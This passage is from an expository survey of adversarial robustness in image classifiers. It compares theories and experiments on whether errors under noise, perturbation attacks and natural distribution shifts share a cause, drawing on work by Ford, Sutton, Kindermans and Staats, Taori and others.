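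The clean image has no such guarantee, because it is at the centre of the noise, where almost none of the copies land. Suppose a classifier of CIFAR-10 images were right everywhere within a distance of 5.71 of a clean image and wrong everywhere beyond. About 1% of the image's noisy copies at $\sigma = 0.1$ would fall outside that sphere, and a typical copy would be only about 0.17 from an error, as the theorem requires. But the clean image would be 5.71 from its nearest error, about 25 times as far as the linear formula predicts. The formula can also overestimate the distance, since a tiny region of errors beside the clean image would hardly affect the noise error rate. Its accuracy for clean images therefore depends on the shape of real error sets, which has to be measured.

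### Measurements on real networks

For test images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Ford and colleagues compared the noise level $\sigma$ at which a network misclassified 1% of an image's noisy copies with the distance from the clean image to the nearest error. They used PGD to search for that error. If the decision boundary were flat, the distance would be $2.33\sigma$. They tested ordinary networks, networks trained on noisy images, and an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network.

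Most of the results lay close to the predicted line, but this agreement was reported only as a plot, without a statistic for how good the fit was. Each point is the median of 50 images, which smooths out differences between individual images. PGD can miss errors, so the true distances may be shorter than the plotted ones. The search also stopped at a distance of 1, so an image whose nearest error was farther away would be counted as 1.

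The adversarially trained network fell farthest from the line, with errors farther from clean images than its noise error rate predicted. A single noise measurement would therefore have underestimated its resistance to attack. Training on noise and adversarial training both raised the tolerable noise level and the distance to the nearest error compared with ordinary training, but training on noise had the larger effect on the noise level and adversarial training had the larger effect on the distance.

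Individual pictures fit the predicted distances less closely than the medians do. The researchers drew flat slices through the space of images, each passing through a clean picture, an error found with noise and an error found with PGD. The network labelled a small share of the noisy copies of one CIFAR-10 picture "frog". The predicted distance to the nearest "frog" error was 0.081, but the nearest one PGD found was at 0.159. (The paper gives the share as 0.21%, which would predict 0.115. The printed prediction of 0.081 fits a share of 2.1%, so one of the figures is probably a misprint.) For an ImageNet picture of a panda, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". The predicted distance to that error was 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189.

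When the attack on the panda was allowed to produce any wrong label, it reached "indri", a kind of lemur, at a distance of only 0.024. If that boundary were flat, the network should have labeled about 38% of the noisy copies "indri". The poodle comparison is therefore weak evidence of how close this picture was to its nearest error of any kind.

In both of these slices, the noise error and the PGD error lay in one connected region with a nearly straight edge. This doesn't fit well with Szegedy and colleagues' idea that attacks find isolated pockets that random sampling misses. In these slices, the PGD error differed from the rest of the region only in being closer to the clean picture. Some slices were less tidy, and in one of them the noise error and the PGD error had different wrong labels.

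Fawzi and colleagues had also tested the flat-boundary prediction, and measured the fit better. They restricted an attack to combinations of $m$ random directions. If the boundary is flat, the smallest successful change should be $\sqrt{n/m}$ times as large as that of an unrestricted attack, where $n$ is the number of values in the image. With $m = n/100$, the predicted factor was ten. For four networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, the changes were 4% to 10% larger than predicted, averaged over 1,000 images.

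This is good evidence that boundaries are fairly flat near ordinary images, but it doesn't fully cover random noise, which has a single random direction. An attack limited to one direction in a hundred still has about 30 to choose from on CIFAR-10. The theory also requires a flatter boundary as the number of directions falls, so its requirement is strictest for a single direction. Fawzi and colleagues did draw slices of the boundary that looked nearly flat, except where the regions of several classes met.

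To test the isoperimetric bound, Ford and colleagues took 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and ran 200 steps of PGD from every copy. All five networks came close to the bound, so their noisy images were about as far from errors as their error rates allowed. For the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, most of the increase in distance to the nearest error came from making fewer errors in noise. The link between noise errors and nearby errors is thus strongest for images that are already noisy.

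Resistance to small crafted changes does not always come with resistance to noise. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network withstands small pixel changes, but its accuracy in noise at $\sigma = 0.3$ is 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. It seems to have learned to threshold the pixels, which works because the digits are nearly black and white. Rounding each pixel to black or white removes small changes but not large ones, and it produces a decision boundary that is far from flat. Ford and colleagues treat MNIST as a special case.

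### From noisy copies to clean photographs

The argument begins with mistakes on noisy copies, which are not intrinsic errors. A network could label every clean photograph correctly, mislabel 1% of the noisy copies, and still have misclassified images very close to the photographs. If its boundary were flat, the formula would give the same distance whether its clean test error was 0% or 5%.

In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) give an artificial example. They cut a ball of radius 1 in half, move the halves apart slightly and treat each half as one class. A flat boundary in the gap classifies every clean point correctly. In many dimensions, though, nearly all of a half-ball's volume lies close to its flat face. If the gap is 0.1 wide and there are 3,072 dimensions, their bound implies that a change of 0.1 can move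 at least 97.9% of the points across the boundary. An attacker can therefore fool this classifier on almost every input even though it has no intrinsic errors.

Other researchers have started from errors on clean data and proved that, for certain simple data distributions, any nonzero test error means that most inputs lie near an error. Ford and colleagues point out that such proofs need an exact description of the distribution and so mostly concern toy problems. Nobody has such a description for photographs, but the distribution of Gaussian noise is known exactly because the experimenter adds it. Starting from noise therefore makes the theorem usable on real networks, but the theorem can't explain errors on clean images, such as calling a candle a jack-o'-lantern.

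One of their slices does connect a clean error to a crafted one. It passes through a correctly classified picture, an unaltered test picture that the network mislabels "elephant", and a heavily altered copy of the first picture that it also labels "elephant". The two errors lie in one connected region, and the altered copy is farther from the first picture than the unaltered error is. If this were typical, intrinsic errors and heavily altered images would lie in the same regions of the error set. One slice can't establish that, and errors so far apart in a region may have different causes. A rival explanation is that attacks push images off the *data manifold*, the small part of all possible pixel arrays that the process generating the images could produce. Kindermans and Staats (2022) tested this explanation on an artificial task in *When adversarial examples are excusable*.

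The argument also assumes that noise leaves the correct label unchanged. Ford and colleagues do not test this assumption, and it becomes doubtful in heavy noise. It takes heavier noise to bring a more robust network to an error rate of 1%, so the assumption is least safe for the most robust networks.

Without the assumption that a noisy copy still shows a cat, the nearby errors would remain, but the explanation for them would change. The linear calculation measures how often the network's answer changes, and if a flat boundary accounts for those changes, that boundary also passes close to the clean image. A change of 0.23 is too small to alter what the picture shows, so a new answer there is a mistake. If a noisy copy no longer shows a cat, however, a different answer for that copy is not a mistake, and the nearby error would come from the flatness of the boundary rather than from mistakes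 in noise.

### Classifiers that withstand heavy noise

Sutton and colleagues' main result seems to count against this view. They found networks that resist large random changes but fail under small crafted ones, which they call the paradox of apparent stability. They concluded that random noise is a poor way to detect weakness to crafted changes.

Their first theorem again assumes a flat boundary, at a distance $\epsilon$ from the image. A random change comes from anywhere in a ball of radius $\delta$ around the image, with $\delta$ at least as large as $\epsilon$. The chance that it causes an error is at most

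$$\frac{1}{2}\Big(1-\frac{\epsilon^2}{\delta^2}\Big)^{n/2}$$

This probability is about one in ten million for a CIFAR-10 image and random changes up to ten times as large as the smallest crafted change. It shrinks exponentially as the number of pixels grows.

Sutton and colleagues trained small networks to tell two classes apart, using CIFAR-10, pictures of clothing and German traffic signs, and also tested two ready-made ImageNet networks. They attacked each image by moving it in the direction of the loss gradient and recorded the smallest move that changed the network's answer. Whenever an attack succeeded, they tried 2,000 random changes to the same image, each up to a chosen multiple of that size. The table gives results on test images. For the CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign networks, it gives the median over the pairs of neighbouring classes. The last two columns count an image if at least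 one of the 2,000 random changes caused an error.

| Networks | Images fooled by the attack | Of these, fooled by random changes up to 5 times as large | Up to 10 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 pairs | 89.96% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Traffic-sign pairs | 77.00% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 94.2% | almost none | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.07% | almost none | 1.4% |

As the theory predicts, noise was least effective on ImageNet, whose images have by far the most input values. But the 40.57% for CIFAR-10 is much too high for a flat boundary at the distance the attack found. With a one in ten million chance per try, 2,000 tries should fool at most about 0.02% of the images.

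The most likely reason is that the attack overestimated the distance. It searched along only one gradient direction, so it may have missed a shorter route across the boundary. In one example, it needed a change of 1.94 to make a network mistake a cat for an aeroplane. When the researchers added noise ten times as large, 83 of 2,000 noisy copies (4.15%) produced errors. From that rate, the linear formula puts the nearest error at a distance of about 0.61, less than a third of what the attack found. For an aeroplane, the attack needed 0.39 and the formula gives 0.20. A curved boundary could also explain part of the difference.

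### Whether the two results conflict

The theories don't conflict, because both rest on the same geometry. They differ in how they set the size of the noise as the number of pixels grows. Ford and colleagues fix the noise per pixel, so its total length grows with $\sqrt{n}$. Sutton and colleagues fix the total length, so the amount per pixel shrinks. If we set $\delta = \sigma\sqrt{n}$ in their theorem, the bound approaches

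$$\frac{1}{2}e^{-\epsilon^2/2\sigma^2}$$

as $n$ grows, and this no longer depends on $n$. In the example with 1% errors, it comes to 3.3%, which is consistent because the theorem gives only an upper limit.

The linear formula gives both results. The next table shows the share of noisy copies that a classifier with a flat boundary would get wrong, for noise of different lengths.

| Length of noise, as a multiple of the distance to the nearest error | 3,072 numbers | 150,528 numbers |
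|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1 in 70 million | practically zero |
| 25 | 1.3% | practically zero |
| 50 | 13% | about 4 in $10^{15}$ |
| 150 | 36% | 0.5% |

Sutton and colleagues mostly tested multiples of ten and below, where errors are extremely rare. Ford and colleagues chose noise that produced errors in 1% of copies. For a flat boundary, this corresponds to a multiple of about 24 on CIFAR-10 and far more on ImageNet. The same network can therefore look stable in the first kind of test and show errors in the second.

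Sutton and colleagues also show why the gap between classes matters. If the two half-balls touch, most points lie so close to the boundary that random noise causes errors at a steady rate, however many dimensions there are. If a gap of fixed width separates them, random noise of a given length moves points towards the boundary by a distance that becomes small compared with the gap as dimensions are added. The gap protects the classifier against such noise, but an attacker can still cross it with one small change in the right direction.

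The two groups disagree about how useful noise is in practice. Sutton and colleagues warn that methods that look for vulnerability by random sampling may need exponentially many samples. Ford and colleagues recommend noise as a quick check on new defences. They tested several published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken, including JPEG compression and random resizing, and none reduced errors in Gaussian noise. If the noise is heavy enough to cause errors in 1% of copies, a few hundred copies give a rough error rate. But the tester then has to infer the distance to the nearest error from that rate, and this inference can fail, as it did for the MNIST network. One group also found that training on noise moderately improved resistance to attack, while the other found little improvement and a large loss of accuracy.

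*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes training networks to withstand most perturbations within a limit instead of all of them. This approach loses less accuracy and takes less computation than adversarial training. It may suit a system exposed only to random disturbances, but an attacker would look for the few perturbations that the network can't withstand.

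## The view that crafted attacks exploit something different

A network can be nearly perfect on photographs and still fail on pictures that no camera would take, because it never trained on any. According to the *off-manifold hypothesis*, perturbation attacks exploit this weakness. On this view, intrinsic errors lie on the data manifold, which is the set of images the world can produce, and mostly near the true border between two classes, where a person might hesitate too. A perturbation attack moves the image off the manifold, where training has done little to make the network's answers correct.

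Both kinds of error belong to the error set that Ford and colleagues define, but if the hypothesis is right, they have different causes. A network could then become nearly free of one kind while still making the other.

### Why the nearest error could lie off the manifold

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, give a geometric explanation. Suppose all photographs lie on a flat horizontal sheet in the middle of a room, with cats in some patches and guacamole in others. Every other point in the room is a pixel array that doesn't look like a photograph. Shamir and colleagues argue that a network separates the two classes with a nearly horizontal boundary close to the sheet, which dips just under the cats and rises just over the guacamole, rather than with an upright wall between the patches. If everything above the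 boundary counts as "cat", every photograph gets the right label. But a tiny step straight down takes a cat across the boundary, even though the nearest picture of guacamole is far away on the sheet.

They think training produces this boundary in two phases. The boundary starts in a random position, and corrections for misclassified training images first pull it close to the sheet, then bend it into shallow dimples around each cluster. They observed both phases in small networks trained on points along a line in a plane, or on a plane in three-dimensional space. The model also explains why most perturbations look like faint noise and not like guacamole, because the step is roughly at right angles to the directions in which photographs differ from one another.

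It offers another explanation of the relabelling experiment, in which Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on attacked images with the wrong labels that still classified many clean images correctly. Suppose the first network's boundary runs 1 unit below the cats. The attack moves each cat down by 2 units, and the experimenter labels the resulting picture "guacamole". The second network must learn a boundary above these pictures. If it runs 1 unit above them, it is in the same place as the first network's boundary, so the second network labels the original cats correctly. Shamir and colleagues say that this does not necessarily contradict the explanation based on non-robust features.

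Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimated how much of the space outside the manifold a network assigns to a class. They started from random noise and changed the pixels until the network's confidence in the class passed 90%. After collecting many such pictures, they estimated how many dimensions the pictures varied in, using the participation ratio

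$$d_{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the pictures along the $j$th of a set of perpendicular directions. With variances of 4, 4 and 0, for example, the ratio is 64/32 = 2. For real CIFAR-10 pictures of one class, it was about 10. For pictures that an ordinary network confidently assigned to the class, it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, and these pictures looked like noise.

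The searches started from noise, which varies in every direction, and this may explain part of the high figure. Still, the searches on such networks did not have to go far, as we would expect if each class's region came close to almost every point. Across 18 networks, those that resisted attacks better had regions with fewer dimensions, although the ratio was still about 250 for the most robust.

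### The Squiggles experiment

The hypothesis is hard to test on photographs because nobody can specify exactly which pixel arrays are on the manifold. A different lens or a compression program changes an image slightly, but the result is still a photograph. Kindermans and Staats therefore created Squiggles, an artificial task in which a known process generates every image. Each image shows a curve, and the network has to classify whether the curve crosses itself.

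The process starts from a list of random numbers called the latent code. In the version they studied most closely, 1,200 numbers define 300 sine waves that together trace the curve. A program takes 100 points along the curve, joins them with straight lines and checks whether any cross, which determines the correct label. It then draws the curve on a 60-by-60-pixel grid, shading each pixel according to its distance from the nearest point.

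Because the process is known, an attacker who changes only the latent code always produces another genuine squiggle, which stays on the manifold. The program can also recompute the correct label after each change, so nobody has to assume the label has stayed the same. Gradients can pass from the image back to the code, so PGD can search through codes the same way it searches through pixels.

Kindermans and Staats trained a ResNet-34 on 66 million images, about 55 times the number in the ImageNet training set. They used each image only once to approximate unlimited training data, so that a shortage of examples would not explain the network's failures. The network classified 98.75% of 98,304 test images correctly, whereas always answering "does not cross" would score about 65%. The same design reached 89.35% with about 33,000 training images and 97.95% with 2 million.

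They estimated each image's difficulty by how far its code had to move before the correct label changed, trying nine distances from 0.01875 to 4.8 and recording the smallest that worked. A separate network, trained on curves from a different generator, supplied the direction of movement, so the measure was less likely to be affected by the tested network's mistakes. Of the misclassified images, 53% were within 0.01875 of the true border, compared with 6% of all images. Given the overall error rate of 1.25%, the network must have misclassified about 11% of the images closest to the border and only 0.6% of the others. In many of the misclassified images, the change in the correct label was hard for a person to see.

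They then attacked the network's input pixels with a change of l2 size 0.15, which is very hard to see, and accuracy fell from 98.75% to 12.86%. The errors occurred on easy and difficult images alike. The most damaging attack on the latent code reduced accuracy only to 94.8%. The images it succeeded on were closer to the true border than typical images, but not as close as the images the network got wrong without an attack.

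A change of 0.15 in the pixels is not comparable to a change of 0.15 in the code, but 94.8% is the lowest accuracy under the attack on the code at any of the nine sizes, reached at 0.075. Larger changes often changed the correct label too, or made the curve easier to classify. An attacker who tried all nine sizes on each image would cause at least as many errors as the best single size, so 94.8% may be somewhat too high. Even so, the attack on the code caused errors on about 5% of images, compared with 87% for the pixel attack.

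In another test, Kindermans and Staats trained the network on images with Gaussian noise (standard deviation 0.08) added to every pixel. The noise was typically 32 times as large in l2 distance as the pixel attack. Adding it in effect thickens the manifold, because the training data now includes pictures near clean squiggles. After this training, accuracy under the same attack was 92.84%, and the remaining errors were mostly near the true border, like ordinary mistakes.

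The noise result supports the off-manifold hypothesis, but it also fits the view of Ford and colleagues, who would expect a network with fewer errors in noise to have its nearest error farther away. PGD also remained much more effective than random noise of the same size, although both kinds of altered image were equally likely under the training noise. So whether an image belongs to the training distribution does not fully determine whether the network classifies it correctly. The attack on the latent code is better evidence for the hypothesis, because it searches for errors without leaving the original manifold.

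Noise training also became less effective at higher resolution. Kindermans and Staats repeated the experiment with images of 120 by 120 pixels, where the l2 size must double to give the same average change per pixel. Accuracy under the most damaging attack on the code was 98.62%, but the noise-trained network's accuracy under a pixel attack of size 0.30 was 88.52%, lower than in the smaller images. They doubt noise training could scale indefinitely, because the space around the manifold grows so quickly with the number of pixels.

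### Attacks on known and learned manifolds

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, had already made a similar comparison using the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. Their program moved, rotated, scaled and slanted each letter at random. For each image altered by an ordinary pixel attack, they searched for the closest image the program could produce in the same font. The closest image was almost always the original, so the attack had left the manifold at nearly a right angle.

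This is not very surprising, because once the letter and font are fixed, only six numbers describe the letter's position and shape, while the image has 784 pixels. A change in a random direction would also leave the manifold at nearly a right angle, with less than 1% of its squared length along the manifold. Random noise causes far fewer errors than an attack, though, so leaving the manifold is not enough to explain why attacks work. An attack must also change the image in a direction in which the network's answer changes quickly, and Shamir and colleagues try to explain why such directions exist.

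Stutz and colleagues then searched for errors among the images the program could produce. They define an on-manifold adversarial example as an altered image $\tilde{x}$ that the classifier $f$ gets wrong although the original label $y$ is still the most likely correct one:

$$f(\tilde{x}) \neq y, \qquad p(y\mid\tilde{x}) > p(y'\mid\tilde{x}) \text{ for every } y' \neq y$$

Errors on the manifold existed but were much harder to find than ordinary attacks. They became rarer as the researchers trained the network on more images and its test error fell, while the success rate of ordinary pixel attacks hardly changed. Stutz and colleagues conclude that errors on the manifold are ordinary failures to generalise, whether someone searches for them or not, and that pixel attacks exploit something else.

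No program could describe the manifold for handwritten characters or pictures of clothing, so the researchers trained generative models to approximate it. A generative model turns a short list of numbers into an image that resembles its training data. The link between test error and on-manifold attacks remained, but it was weaker for clothing. On celebrity faces, most of the on-manifold attacks did not look realistic.

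In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) used the same method on a wider range of images and came to a different conclusion. The table shows the accuracy of networks trained in the usual way.

| Images | Clean | Pixel attack (PGD) | Attack through a generative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.82% | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.80% | 5.39% | 3.41% |
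| ImageNet | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |

On photographs, searching through a generative model was about as damaging as changing the pixels directly, but in Squiggles it did little harm. This may be because 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures leave many more gaps in what a network has learned than 66 million squiggles do. But the generated images could also differ a lot from the originals, and a generative model can produce images that are not on the true manifold. Xiao and colleagues used models that took the correct class as an input, which should keep the label the same, but they had no program that could check the labels.

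They also ran a test on CIFAR-10 that limited the size of the pixel change. It restricted the attack to either the 500 directions in which training pictures of a class vary most or the 500 in which they vary least. Accuracy fell to 12% with the high-variation directions and 22% with the low-variation ones, so directions typical of the data did more damage. However, 500 directions are far more than the 10 to 20 dimensions that Salvatore and colleagues estimate for a CIFAR-10 class. Most combinations of those directions would not look like photographs, so an attack limited to them can still leave the manifold.

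### Interactions between patches of an image

If the two kinds of error have different causes, they may also look different inside the network. Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Understanding of Misclassification*, compared how parts of an image combine to affect the network's answer. They divided images into patches and hid different sets of them. Let $f(S)$ be the log-odds the network gives the correct class when only the patches in $S$ are visible. The interaction between patches $i$ and $j$ is

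$$\Delta f(i,j,S) = f(S\cup\{i,j\}) - f(S\cup\{i\}) - f(S\cup\{j\}) + f(S)$$

Suppose the score for "parrot" is 1 without the eye and beak patches, 2 with only one of them and 6 with both. The interaction is 6 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 3, so the two patches together raise the score by 3 more than the sum of their separate effects. A negative interaction means that their joint effect is less than that sum. The order of an interaction is the number of other patches in view. Low-order interactions mostly reflect local detail, and high-order ones reflect the whole picture.

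Sumiyasu and colleagues conclude that mistakes on clean, attacked and foggy images have different causes. In ResNet-18, the interactions on misclassified clean images were much like those on correctly classified ones. On attacked images, high-order interactions were strongly negative. Fog weakened low-order interactions and moderately strengthened high-order ones.

The pattern varied between networks. In Swin-T, a vision transformer, low-order interactions were negative for misclassified clean images and positive for correctly classified ones, while attacks shifted high-order interactions only slightly. DeiT-Ti, another transformer, showed no clear difference between clean images it got right and wrong.

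The samples included only fifty clean images and fifty foggy ones. The attack was also much stronger than necessary. It changed each pixel by up to 16/255, although in a separate test a limit of 1/255 was enough to fool ResNet-18 on 99.6% of images. An attack that continues well past the first error can push the score of the correct class extremely low, while in many ordinary mistakes the correct class scores almost as high as the one chosen. The difference in interactions may therefore partly reflect how badly wrong the network was, rather than why it was wrong. Comparing clean and attacked mistakes with similar scores for the correct class would help separate these explanations.

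*GeoDetect* (2026) reports another internal difference in CLIP, where attacks shift an image's representation towards directions that are rare among clean images. This is also an off-manifold effect, but the manifold is that of the network's representations rather than the pixels.

### One detector for both kinds of error

Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019), in *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, found that a network's output usually stays much the same when a correctly classified image is flipped left to right, enlarged slightly or shifted a little. The output tends to change more when the network has misclassified the image, whether the error is intrinsic or caused by a crafted attack.

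They measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If $F_c(x)$ is the network's confidence in class $c$ for image $x$, and $t(x)$ is the transformed image, the divergence is

$$D_{KL} = \sum_c F_c(x)\,\log\frac{F_c(x)}{F_c(t(x))}$$

If a flip changes the confidences in two classes from 90% and 10% to 85% and 15%, the divergence is about 0.01. If it changes them to 50% each, the divergence is about 0.37. The detector rejects an image when the divergence is above a chosen threshold, and the classifier needs no retraining.

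Bahat and colleagues scored the detector by how often it would rank a randomly chosen error above a randomly chosen correct answer. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Using a left-to-right flip, the detector scored 0.966 on untargeted attacks against an ImageNet network, and 0.936 and 0.976 on attacks against two CIFAR-10 networks. For ordinary mistakes on ImageNet, a similar detector scored 0.852, only slightly better than the 0.842 from flagging low-confidence answers. A small network trained to recognise ordinary mistakes from several transformed copies of an image scored 0.875.

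Instability is a much clearer sign of an attack than of an intrinsic error. On ImageNet, attacked images typically had higher divergences than ordinary mistakes. The detector still worked against attacks that made the network confidently wrong, whereas checking for low confidence failed. A perturbation may depend on the exact arrangement of the pixels, which a flip disturbs, while an ordinary mistake may be unstable because the picture is hard to classify. The two kinds of error could therefore have different causes even though the detector works on both.

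An attacker can also hide this sign by making an attacked image as stable under a flip as a correctly classified one. When Bahat and colleagues designed targeted attacks to fool both the classifier and the flip detector, all of them succeeded with only slightly larger changes to the image. Focusing the detector on the classes with the highest confidence reduced the success rate to 53% and forced the attacker to make visible changes. Even the detector's best protection did not force untargeted attackers to make easily visible changes.

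### Mistakes that ordinary cameras produce

The Squiggles result comes from a network trained on an enormous amount of accurate data and tested on images from the same source. These conditions are rare with photographs. In ImageNet-A, a network classified a candle as a jack-o'-lantern. This is an intrinsic error, but to a person the image is nowhere near the border between the two classes. Squiggles also has no background cues, such as the grass behind cows in photographs, so it cannot test what happens when a network has learned a shortcut. Even in Squiggles, 47% of the ordinary mistakes were outside the band closest to the true border.

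Differences that nobody would notice between ordinary camera images can also change a network's answer. In a 2021 study, researchers filmed motionless objects with a fixed camera, so that successive frames differed mainly in camera noise. A detector misclassified 33 of 90 frames of a single-celled alga filmed through a microscope, and an ImageNet network labelled a pen "revolver" in 60% of the frames from a webcam. The differences between frames were often larger than the changes made by crafted attacks, but the frames still looked the same to a person.

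These frames all came from a real camera, so the network's answer changed while the images stayed on the manifold. A pen is also not close to being a revolver, so the result counts against the claim that such puzzling errors occur only off the manifold. But it doesn't show how common they are, because the researchers moved the pen until the network's answer began to flicker and only then recorded the frames. At that position, the image was already very close to the network's boundary, and ordinary camera noise was enough to push it across.

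## Whether curing one kind of error cures the other

Researchers can test whether intrinsic errors and perturbation attacks come from the same fault by training a network to resist one kind of error and then counting how often it makes the other. If they share a fault, a training method that repairs it should reduce both kinds of error, but if their causes are separate, a method could remove most errors of one kind without reducing the other.

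Ford and colleagues predict a close link only between mistakes on noisy copies and errors very near a clean photograph. They say their account allows for a method that makes a network more robust but less accurate on clean images. The off-manifold hypothesis predicts that more training images will reduce intrinsic errors but do little about attacks, as happened with Squiggles. Ilyas and colleagues' account of hidden features suggests a trade-off, because adversarial training makes a network give up patterns that an attacker can change, and some of those patterns help it classify ordinary images. Shortcut learning fits either result, depending on whether a method removes the cue behind a particular mistake.

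Such tests alone can't settle whether the two kinds of error share a cause. Even if they do, a treatment that reduces one kind may fail on the other because it is crude. A single treatment may also reduce both kinds when their causes are unrelated.

### Early attempts on ImageNet-A

Hendrycks and colleagues trained ResNet-50 in several ways and tested each resulting network on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs they had selected for difficulty. Because the networks all had the same architecture, differences in their scores came from the training.

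| Training | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.17% |
| Adversarial training | 1.68% |
| Pictures repainted with the textures of artworks | 2.30% |
| AugMix (combines several distortions of a picture) | 3.8% |
| Cutout (hides random patches) | 4.4% |
| Mixup (blends two pictures and their labels) | 6.6% |
| CutMix (pastes part of one picture into another) | 7.3% |
| Places365, a collection of scenes, before ImageNet | 1.56% |
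| ImageNet-21K before ImageNet | 11.41% |

Adversarial training reduced the number of correctly classified pictures by about 37 out of 7,500. This drop is too small to prove that the training does harm, especially when accuracy is so close to the 0.5% expected from guessing. But if both kinds of error had the same cause and adversarial training fixed it, accuracy should have risen a lot.

Training on the repainted pictures makes texture a less reliable cue, and Hendrycks and colleagues had named texture as a cause of mistakes on ImageNet-A. It had greatly improved accuracy on synthetic corruptions, but it raised accuracy on ImageNet-A by only 0.13 points. Either texture causes few of these mistakes, or a network that stops relying on it still fails for other reasons.

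ImageNet-21K has about 14 million pictures, roughly ten times as many as the usual training set, and it helped more than any change to the training pictures. A better design helped even more. Res2Net-50, a modified ResNet-50, reached 14.59% without the extra pictures.

### Training on noise and on attacks

The best early evidence that one cure can work for both kinds of error comes from Ford and colleagues, who found that training on noisy images and adversarial training each helped against both noise and perturbation attacks. The table shows the accuracy of three of their CIFAR-10 networks on corrupted test images, averaged over five strengths of each corruption.

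| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Noise training (σ up to 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All corruptions | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| JPEG compression | 77.2% | 85.4% | 90.0% |
| Brightness | 94.0% | 87.1% | 91.8% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |

Adversarial training and noise training both greatly reduced accuracy on the fog and contrast corruptions. At the greatest strength of the contrast corruption, accuracy fell from 85.7% with ordinary training to 55.3% with adversarial training and 19.4% with noise training. In the heaviest fog, it fell from 76.6% to 44.2% and 38.0%, respectively. An ImageNet network trained on noise also lost about 6 points on each of these corruptions, though it gained 7.6 points overall.

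When Ford and colleagues added more noise during training on CIFAR-10, raising the upper limit on σ to 0.4, average accuracy dropped to 74.7%, below that of the ordinary network.

In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) removed fine detail from pictures and restored it gradually until each network gave the right answer. Adversarially trained networks needed less of the detail, so they apparently rely more on coarse patterns of light and dark. Fog and low contrast weaken those patterns, which could explain why these networks do badly in fog, but this remains a conjecture.

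These results support Ford and colleagues' claim about noise, but they are much weaker evidence for a general cure, because the average over all corruptions depends on which ones a benchmark includes. The ordinary network could have scored highest on a benchmark with several kinds of fog and only one kind of noise.

### Accuracy beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts

A network may do better on unfamiliar photographs simply because it is a better classifier. Suppose one network correctly labels 80% of ordinary test images and 75% of images from a new source, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second is slightly more accurate on the new images, but its accuracy fell by 14 points, compared with only 5 for the first.

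*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, by Rohan Taori and five colleagues, uses this example to introduce *effective robustness*, which is accuracy under a distribution shift beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is the accuracy of network $f$ on ordinary test images, and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is its accuracy on the shifted ones. $\beta(x)$ is the accuracy on shifted images that we would expect from an ordinarily trained network with accuracy $x$ on ordinary images. Taori and colleagues estimated $\beta$ by converting the accuracies of many such networks to log-odds, $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$ for an accuracy of $a$, and fitting a straight line to the results.

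Suppose the shift halves the odds of a correct answer for every ordinary network. At 80% accuracy, the odds fall from 4 to 1 to 2 to 1, which is 66.7% accuracy. At 90%, they fall from 9 to 1 to 4.5 to 1, or 81.8%. The first network's actual accuracy under the shift is 75%, so its effective robustness is 75 − 66.7 = 8.3 points. The second network's is 76%, so its effective robustness is 76 − 81.8 = −5.8 points.

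High effective robustness doesn't guarantee that a training method is worth using. Imagine that someone produced the first network by applying a special method to an ordinary network that had scored 90% and 81.8%. The result is 8.3 points above the line, but its accuracy on the new images has fallen by 6.8 points. Taori and colleagues call this second comparison *relative robustness*:

$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

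where $f'$ is the network with the special training and $f$ the one without it. A useful method should make both $\rho$ and $\tau$ positive.

### Altered images against new photographs

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions. The networks included 78 with ordinary training, 86 with some method meant to increase robustness and 30 trained on much more data. Some conditions were synthetic shifts, which alter existing pictures with noise, blur, artificial fog or a PGD attack. Others were natural shifts, which use only unaltered photographs, such as those in ObjectNet or in ImageNetV2, a test set whose makers collected new pictures by repeating the original ImageNet procedure.

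For networks with ordinary training, a straight line relating accuracy on ImageNet to accuracy on ImageNetV2 accounted for almost all of the variation ($r^2$ = 1.00). For ObjectNet, $r^2$ was 0.95. Most of the special methods left networks close to the same line. Across the networks without ordinary training, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (accuracy beyond what the line predicts) had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to perturbation attacks, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one.

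This is evidence against a general cure, but the figures probably overstate how unrelated the two kinds of error are. Few networks rose far above the ImageNetV2 line, and among those more accurate than ResNet-50, the best had an effective robustness of only about 2 points. When a quantity varies so little, noise can hide a real relation. The attacks were also weak, changing each pixel value by at most 2/255 in the l∞ tests.

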